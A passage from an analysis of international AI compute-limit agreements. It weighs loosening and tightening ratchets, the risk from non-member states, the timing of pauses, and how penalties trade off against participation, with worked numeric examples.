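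Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite design, a ratchet that allows rules only to become looser. It reassures states that fear new burdens after joining, but they think it is often unreasonable because governments may need to add restrictions as evidence of danger comes in. This design would make most sense if the first rules were very strict.

As software improves, developers can do more with the same compute, so a fixed limit becomes looser without a vote. A high threshold for loosening the limit does little about this. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol suggests one way to deal with it, since its 50% cut in CFCs applied unless a large majority voted to stop it. A training limit could likewise fall by two-thirds each year unless parties with 85% of the votes chose to suspend the cut. Opponents of the cut would have to assemble a coalition, and any party with more than 15% of the votes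 could preserve the cut by not voting to suspend it.

The objection is that members could be stuck with a limit that turned out to be unnecessary, and that governments expecting this will stay out. Expiry dates would partly address this. Emergency cuts could lapse after 30 days, as in both MIRI-linked drafts, and the whole arrangement could come up for renewal after a few years, as Finke proposes.

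### Outsiders under a strict limit

The danger from a single outsider depends on how low the limit is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A thousand H100 chips at full speed reach 10^24 in about 12 days. Reaching 10^27 takes a hundred thousand of them almost four months, which few countries could manage.

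Every vote to tighten the limit therefore increases the number of outsiders who could exceed it. An agreement between the United States and China on the lower ceiling would leave 18% of the world's AI compute uncovered, probably several million H100-equivalents. A high ceiling could work with a few members, but a low one needs nearly every country, so the members should bring in more countries before voting for each large cut.

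A model that exceeds the limit isn't necessarily dangerous. An outsider that trains a model at twice the legal size may still be years behind what the members had when they stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries and finds that a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests, because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

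But the reply weakens with time. As chips multiply during a pause, a country that secretly resumes can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Joint, verified safety research extends it to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but a limit that can't be renewed or adjusted within about two years looks risky in this example.

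### Penalties and participation

Stronger penalties make members less likely to cheat, but they also make outsiders less likely to join, partly because an inspector's mistake could get an honest state punished. A state that lost chips in shipping looks the same to inspectors as one that moved them to a secret data centre.

In this invented example, membership is worth 2 to an honest state after its costs, and cheating would bring it another 6. Inspectors catch and punish half of all cheaters, but also punish 5% of honest members by mistake. The penalty must exceed 6 ÷ (0.50 − 0.05), or about 13, to deter cheating, and be below 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40, to make joining worthwhile. Any penalty between those limits works. If the error rate rises to 15%, the penalty must be above 17 to deter cheating and below 13 to attract members, so no penalty does both.

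A leading country may need persuading to join even without any penalty. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a country with an 80% chance of winning the race gets a payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement. They suggest that the lagging country could offer it concessions. One might be a larger share of the votes, which would be a smaller sacrifice for the others than money or technology, as long as the rules on equal terms prevent the leader from using its votes against them. The leader would join without concessions if it put the chance of catastrophe at 17% or more.

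The exit penalties in the MIRI-linked drafts are about as heavy as penalties get. They would make governments comply with votes they lost, but could deter any government that expected to lose votes from joining. Milder penalties combined with more accurate inspection would probably bring in more members. The majority would then have to limit its demands on the minority, because members could realistically leave.
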